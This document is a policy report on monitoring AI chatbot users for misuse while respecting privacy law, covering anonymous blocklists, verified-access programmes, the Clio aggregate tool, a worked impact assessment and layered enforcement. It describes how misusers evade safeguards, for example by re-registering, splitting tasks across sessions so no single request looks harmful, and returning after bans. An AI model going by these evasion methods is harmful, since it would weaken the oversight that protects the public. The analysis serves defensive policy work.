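A ban achieves little if the collector can register again the next day. Tsang and colleagues assume that the issuer gives each person only one credential, and they do not try to stop people from registering under several identities. Requiring an email address does little to prevent this, because anyone can create another. A passport check is stronger, but it excludes people without the right documents. To know less about its users after registration, a provider that now accepts an email address might therefore have to demand more proof of identity when they register.

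Lost credentials create another loophole. If the biologist loses her phone, she needs a replacement credential, but the collector could falsely report a loss to get a new one after a ban. Tsang and colleagues suggest giving anyone who reports a loss a temporary credential whose sessions the service can link, and extending the temporary period for people who keep asking for replacements.

The collector could also borrow or buy someone else's credential. Issuers can tie credentials to a chip in the user's phone to make copying harder, but Green warns that these chips vary greatly in quality, and breaking into one cheap phone could be enough to produce many copies. A daily limit on each credential would at least make a copy less useful.

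### How can someone appeal without giving a name?

If the provider wrongly lists one of the biologist's sessions, her device can find the tag on the list, show her which session it came from, and prove that the tag is hers. A reviewer can read that conversation and her explanation and remove the tag without knowing her name or seeing her other sessions. The provider could give her a random case number so she can collect the decision.

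Her best evidence may be a letter from her employer, which would identify her. An anonymous credential could help here too. If her university signed a digital statement that she was an approved researcher, she could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that she held it without revealing her name. The provider could accept the same proof for its special access programme, so that she would not need to appeal.

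The provider has to plan for reversing bans from the start. In the example program for zk-promises, a ban sets the user's reputation to minus infinity, so points added later can't raise it. An AI provider would have to program a way to restore the old score, and the biologist's device would have to keep accepting updates during the ban.

### Does any AI provider use this?

No AI provider seems to have announced an anonymous blocklist, though Apple comes closest. According to the security company IronCore Labs, requests to Apple's AI servers contain no user identifiers, and Apple uses blind signatures to check that the requests come from authorised users. The signatures serve as access tokens, like those of Privacy Pass, so they do not by themselves let Apple ban someone for what they asked.

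Pham and colleagues point out that many other providers require users to register, often with their real identities, before they can use every feature. Some start-ups try to add anonymity from outside by forwarding prompts to AI providers without the user's internet address. The Open Anonymity Project, one such effort, combines this forwarding with blind signatures, according to *Ken Liu*, Augmented Mind's profile of one of the founders. The founders explain their approach in Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*.

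If an AI provider treats a forwarding service as a single customer, all of the service's users could lose access because of one user's misuse, as with the laboratory software company. This gives the service a strong reason to run an anonymous blocklist itself, since it needs to remove that user without finding out who they are.

### Would the data still be personal?

The issuer's list of registered people is clearly personal data for the issuer. A tag on its own may not be personal data for the provider if the provider has no realistic means of identifying the person behind it, as in *EDPS v SRB*. The same would apply to another company that received only the tag. A provider that ran both the issuer and the chatbot could not trace a tag mathematically, but a regulator would probably ask whether it could trace one from payments, internet addresses or the times of requests.

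But the provider stores each tag with a record of the conversation, and that is likely to matter more. The text may contain the biologist's name or enough about her work to identify her, and her colleagues' emails are about identifiable people even if she can't be identified. The provider would be wise to treat the conversations, and any tags and flags stored with them, as personal data.

If none of the data were personal, a wrongly blocked user would lose the GDPR's rights to an explanation and human review. Even if the data is personal, a company that can show it cannot identify someone does not normally have to answer that person's request for access or correction. Under Article 11, it must answer if the person provides additional information that makes identification possible. The biologist could argue that proving the tag is hers is enough, and ask for the conversation, the flag and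 the reviewer's notes.

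## Which monitoring designs can meet both demands?

An anonymous blocklist can keep the collector out after a ban, but the provider must first detect him. This section compares six monitoring designs against the same legal tests. The provider must have a legal ground, follow the rules on sensitive data and automated decisions, justify how long it keeps its records, and let users contest the results.

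### Four ways to use a flag

The simplest design blocks dangerous requests and keeps no data about the sender. It catches openly harmful requests even from new accounts, but it misses harmful tasks split across several requests and lets a user try as many wordings as he likes. If the classifier wrongly flags the biologist's questions, the system will refuse them every day, because a reviewer has no file in which to record that her work is legitimate.

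A short-lived counter adds a few days of memory, similar to OpenAI's usual seven-day limit for API customers. It catches multi-day hacking campaigns and people who keep probing the safeguards, but it mostly misses someone who asks a few questions a month.

With an expiring score, a high total only queues the account for a person's decision. This catches repeated misuse over weeks or months, but not someone who collects information through questions that rarely trigger a flag. It works best when one person uses one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and a score for that account would have combined all their activity.

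The harshest design keeps every flag for years and automatically bans any account that reaches a set limit, say three flags. If the classifier has a 50% chance of flagging each biologist in each period, as in the earlier example, this design would ban 98% of the biologists within 12 periods. It would also ban frequent misusers quickly, but they may soon return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and the operator returned within days.

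### Verified access for experts

With verified access, the model by default refuses risky questions in a sensitive field. Users who prove who they are and why they need the answers get fewer refusals. The provider then relies less on guessing users' intentions from their questions.

In two cases in Anthropic's September report, researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. The safety classifier let most of the work through by design, and Anthropic concluded that no classifier could both permit the beneficial uses and stop the harmful ones. It now considers trusted user programmes the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. The earlier calculation also supports such programmes, since biologists made up 98% of the innocent people with two flags.

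Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access for security work since October 2026:

- Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people.
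- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden at every level. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organisations. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity and affiliation and whether the research fits the institution's mission. The organisation must report suspected misuse of its access within 24 hours. A separate biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

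An identity check does not reveal what someone will do with the model's answers. A verified scientist may have bad intentions, or a thief may take over her account. OpenAI says the checks in its cybersecurity programme are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The programmes' pages give no figures for refused applicants or for misuse by approved ones, so it is hard to tell how well verification works.

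Verified access also does not fully replace monitoring. Anthropic requires members of its programme to accept data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

### Studying groups of conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for finding patterns across many conversations without showing analysts any single one. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

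1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. The software groups similar answers.
3. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes groups whose descriptions contain private information.

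An analyst using Clio might see that 3,000 conversations were about vaccine storage, but could not open a biologist's individual conversation. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can help the biologist by showing where a classifier makes mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged groups of conversations about job applications, computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A provider could similarly find that its classifier wrongly flags conversations about vaccine research, and correct it without profiling any user.

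It can also reveal coordinated misuse. One large group consisted of requests from many accounts for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, found that they were working together and removed them.

For safety work, Anthropic had to use Clio differently. It turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Once they trace a result to an account, the provider is investigating an individual and needs the same safeguards as for any other profile. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic takes no automated action based solely on Clio's groups.

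Even the safety version is poorly suited to finding the collector. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

The model's descriptions of conversations can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor. A provider that asked it what was suspicious about each chat would therefore overestimate misuse.

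### The designs compared

The ratings in this table assume EU law and a provider that explains its monitoring to users. "Aggregate analysis" means the version of Clio with all its privacy steps.

| Design | Catches | Misses | Legal ground | Sensitive data | Automated decisions | Retention | Contestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking single requests | Openly harmful requests | Split-up tasks, repeated attempts | Passes | Probably passes | Usually passes | Passes | Weak |
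| Short-lived counter | Persistent probing, fast campaigns | Slow projects | Passes | Probably passes | Passes for warnings, doubtful for cut-offs | Passes | Passes if staff can lift a block |
| Expiring score with human decision | Repeated flags over months | Careful collectors, people with several accounts | Probably passes | Depends on the labels | Passes if the review is real | Probably passes | Passes |
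| Long-lived score with automatic bans | Frequent misusers | Careful collectors, people with several accounts | Probably fails | Doubtful | Probably fails | Probably fails | Weak |
| Verified access | Unvetted people who want expert help | Insiders, stolen accounts | Passes | Depends on the identity check | Passes if a person reviews refusals | Passes if the provider deletes the documents | Weak in some current programmes |
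| Aggregate analysis | Large campaigns, classifier errors | Rare individuals | Probably passes | Uncertain | Passes | Passes if the results are anonymous | Little to contest |

The weak rating for contesting single refusals seems fair, even though a user can just ask again. A biologist who is refused all day has in effect lost the service for her work. Without any record, she cannot easily show how often this happens, and the provider cannot fix the problem for her alone.

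Under a broad reading of EU law, nearly every long chat history contains sensitive data, so using any software to read one could be unlawful. The "probably passes" ratings are based on a classifier that detects only conduct, such as requests for weapons instructions, not illness or belief. A classifier that detects suicidal users would need an Article 9 exception in any of these designs. With an expiring score, a reviewer's note can also create sensitive data or criminal offence data if it describes someone as an extremist or a terrorist.

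A provider might defend the long-lived score by pointing to how much harm a biological attack could do. It would still have to show that a shorter period would be much less effective and that its software must be able to ban people without review. In the UK, the automatic ban could now be lawful with safeguards if the software used no special category data, but the other problems would remain.

The face check is the sensitive part of verified access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the system makes a geometric template from a selfie and matches it to the identity document. Such a template is special category data when a company uses it to identify someone. Explicit consent could permit this use if applicants have a real alternative, such as confirmation from their university.

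The current programmes make decisions hard to contest. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification for its cybersecurity programme or give details about the checks behind it. In 2026 it removed some members' access because of an error in its own process, then asked those it emailed to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. In a forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained of repeated rejections even though the identity check had succeeded. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person immediately. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

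Article 22 may apply if software alone rejects a freelance security tester whose work depends on access. The programme pages do not make clear how often a person looks at an individual's application.

Whether Clio's results are anonymous is disputed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system filled with real public chats and invented medical ones. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats, and their answers were almost always right. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the system analysed more at once.

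In 2026, Anthropic had a privacy team at Imperial College London test real results from its tool, and the team could not identify any user in two weeks. Anthropic had asked the team to assume an outsider who works from published results. It considers an attack that plants conversations in the system too impractical to be a serious risk, but Annamalai and colleagues disagree because fraudsters already run large numbers of accounts. Their test results are compatible with the Imperial audit because the two tests gave the attacker different powers. The audit also did not cover Anthropic's internal use of the tool. A provider should therefore publish results only for large groups and treat the internal results as personal data.

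### A worked impact assessment

If the hypothetical provider wants to use an expiring score for biology, it could structure its assessment around the EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), which was open for consultation until June 2026. The plan involves scoring people, monitoring them systematically and preventing them from using a service, which the template lists as separate signs of high risk.

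The provider's purpose in scoring users is to stop them from using its model to develop biological weapons, which breaches the provider's terms. It will not use the score for marketing, for spam or to collect information for the police.

**Evidence of need.** Anthropic's September report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to develop missile guidance software and split the work so that no single session revealed its full intent. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The report's biology cases are weaker evidence, because Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. In 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The provider should therefore also test the score on its own past cases.

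**Less intrusive options.** The template requires evidence that the plan is effective and is the least intrusive way to achieve its aim. Blocking single requests misses tasks split across several requests, and a seven-day counter misses tasks spread over a longer period. Aggregate analysis rarely finds individual misusers. Verified access can greatly reduce the number of biologists in the queue, but it cannot replace the score, because misusers can still ask questions that the model answers for everyone.

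**Error rate among biologists.** For simplicity, suppose a reviewer reads every account with flags in two consecutive periods. As before, the service has 100 misusers and 2,000 biologists, and a careful reviewer recognises 90% of misusers and wrongly bans 2% of innocent users. Now suppose 1,500 of the biologists join a verified access programme, five misusers also pass verification, and the provider stops counting members' flags for approved work.

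| | Score and review only | With verified access |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts reviewed | about 600 | about 220 |
| Biologists reviewed | 500 (25%) | 125 (6%) |
| Biologists wrongly banned | 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Misusers banned | 81 | 77 |

Verification lets 375 biologists avoid a review, but it also lets about four more misusers escape a ban. The provider would have to decide whether this trade-off is acceptable, and could catch some of those misusers by monitoring separately for stolen accounts.

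These figures cover a single round. A biologist who goes through four reviews a year, each with a 2% chance of a wrongful ban, has almost an 8% chance of losing her account within the year. If a second reviewer had to agree to every ban, the chance of a wrongful ban per review would fall to 0.04%, provided the two reviewers made their mistakes independently. They probably would not, because both read the same ambiguous messages. Requiring agreement would also reduce the share of reviewed misusers who get banned from 90% to 81%.

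**Safeguards.** The provider deletes flags after 389 days and stops counting a flag once a reviewer clears it. Its labels describe conduct, and reviewers read the conversation before they see the score. Users can explain themselves before a permanent ban and appeal afterwards. The provider also checks a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. It should ask its data protection officer for advice and some biologists for their views on the plan, since most of the mistakes would affect biologists.

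**Remaining risk.** The template separates harm the system causes when working as designed from harm caused by leaks and malfunctions. In normal operation, a few researchers would still lose their accounts, and others might stop asking legitimate questions. A leak could expose the reviewers' notes. The plan would also miss most people like the collector, because a two-flag rule rarely catches careful misusers.

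Under Article 36 of the GDPR, the provider must consult its data protection authority before it starts the processing if the assessment shows a high risk and the provider's safeguards cannot reduce it enough. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complicated cases. It can also use its ordinary powers, which include prohibiting the processing.

The provider could reasonably conclude that it does not have to consult anyone about this plan, as long as a trial confirms the error rates and people can get their accounts back. That would probably change if it wanted to catch the collector by storing every user's harmless-looking biology questions for a month and having software read them together. Everyone who asks about biology would then be a possible suspect. No safeguard seems likely to remove that risk, so the provider should consult the authority before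 it begins.

### Combining the designs in layers

No design in the table handles every kind of misuse, but a provider can combine several. Minor steps can rely on software and weak evidence because a mistake does the user little harm. Steps that could do more harm should require better evidence.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an answer | One dangerous message | Software | A count for seven days |
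| Delay answers for extra checks | Several flags within a week | Software | The same count |
| Review the account | A high expiring score | Software selects, a person reads | Flags until they expire |
| Restrict one field, such as biology | A written finding based on specific conversations | A trained reviewer | The finding and its evidence while the restriction lasts |
| Ban the account permanently | The finding and the user's explanation | Two reviewers, one with expertise in the field | A minimal ban record, and the evidence until the appeal ends |
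| Report to the police | A credible threat to someone's life | A specialist reviewer | The report and the messages it relies on |

The provider does not have to take the steps in order. If a user announces an attack for tonight, the case should go straight to a specialist, and the provider can pause the account in the meantime. For other cases, restricting a user's access to one subject is a useful step that most current systems seem to lack. If the biologist temporarily loses access to answers about pathogens, she can still use the chatbot for her letters and code.

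Verified access works alongside these steps. The provider refuses fewer of the biologist's questions and ignores flags for approved work, but verification does not protect her if she asks for help with an attack. When a laboratory uses another company's product, the `safety_identifier` lets the provider apply each step to one researcher rather than to the whole laboratory, as long as its staff can also lift a block.

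Aggregate analysis can improve the first step. If it shows that the classifier often flags vaccine research, the provider can correct the classifier for everyone. If it reveals a new form of misuse, the provider can train the classifier to recognise it. Tracing a group back to its accounts should require a written reason and a person's approval, just like opening a review.

These layers can still miss people who gather information slowly through ordinary-looking questions. Catching more of them would require reading conversations across sessions, and the provider should consult the regulator about doing so. If the regulator agrees, the provider could begin with a few weeks of conversations about pathogens and extend the period only if this finds cases that the other layers missed.

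### Is an identity record any better than a suspicion record?

A privacy advocate could object that verified access only replaces stored suspicions about users with stored copies of their passports. The passport copies may even do more harm if they leak. Someone who stole them along with the conversations would know the names of biologists who work on dangerous pathogens, and would have photos of their faces, which they can't change like a password.

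Anthropic says that Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the documents and selfies, which keeps them off Anthropic's own systems and reduces this risk somewhat. Anthropic remains the controller and sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them. The provider could go further by keeping only the result, such as "approved researcher until June 2028", and having the documents deleted after the check. With an anonymous credential, it would not even need her name.

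The identity record also has advantages for her. She knows it exists, she supplied its contents, and she can correct a wrong date of birth much more easily than a mistaken score of 0.94. At most a few thousand experts need such a record, while suspicion scoring covers all 10 million users.

The objection is strongest for experts without an institution. A retired biologist, for example, cannot join OpenAI's biology research programme on her own. Others may have good reasons not to hand over a passport. The provider should therefore keep human review open to everyone and should not treat refusing verification as a sign of misuse.

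### Does human review expose more than software does?

Software already processes all 10 million users' messages to answer them. Most people would rather a program process a conversation about their marriage than an employee read it, because an employee can remember it, repeat it or recognise the person. Tamkin and colleagues developed Clio partly to avoid having employees read users' conversations, and partly to spare reviewers repetitive and distressing work.

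But avoiding human readers makes errors hard to catch, according to Anthropic. When it let outside researchers study its users' conversations through the tool, some of their questions produced misleading categories, and nobody could read the underlying conversations to check them. An error that would only skew a percentage in a study could, in a system that bans people, lead to a biologist losing her account because nobody noticed that the software had misunderstood her.

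In the worked example with verified access, reviewers read about 220 accounts, or roughly one in 45,000. The provider can limit what they see by showing them the flagged conversations first, with names and unrelated passages removed. Reviewers who need more context would have to give a reason, and the provider would log each conversation they open. When there is no immediate danger, the provider could also ask the user for an explanation before the review goes further. A short letter from the biologist's employer might then make it unnecessary to read the rest of her chats.
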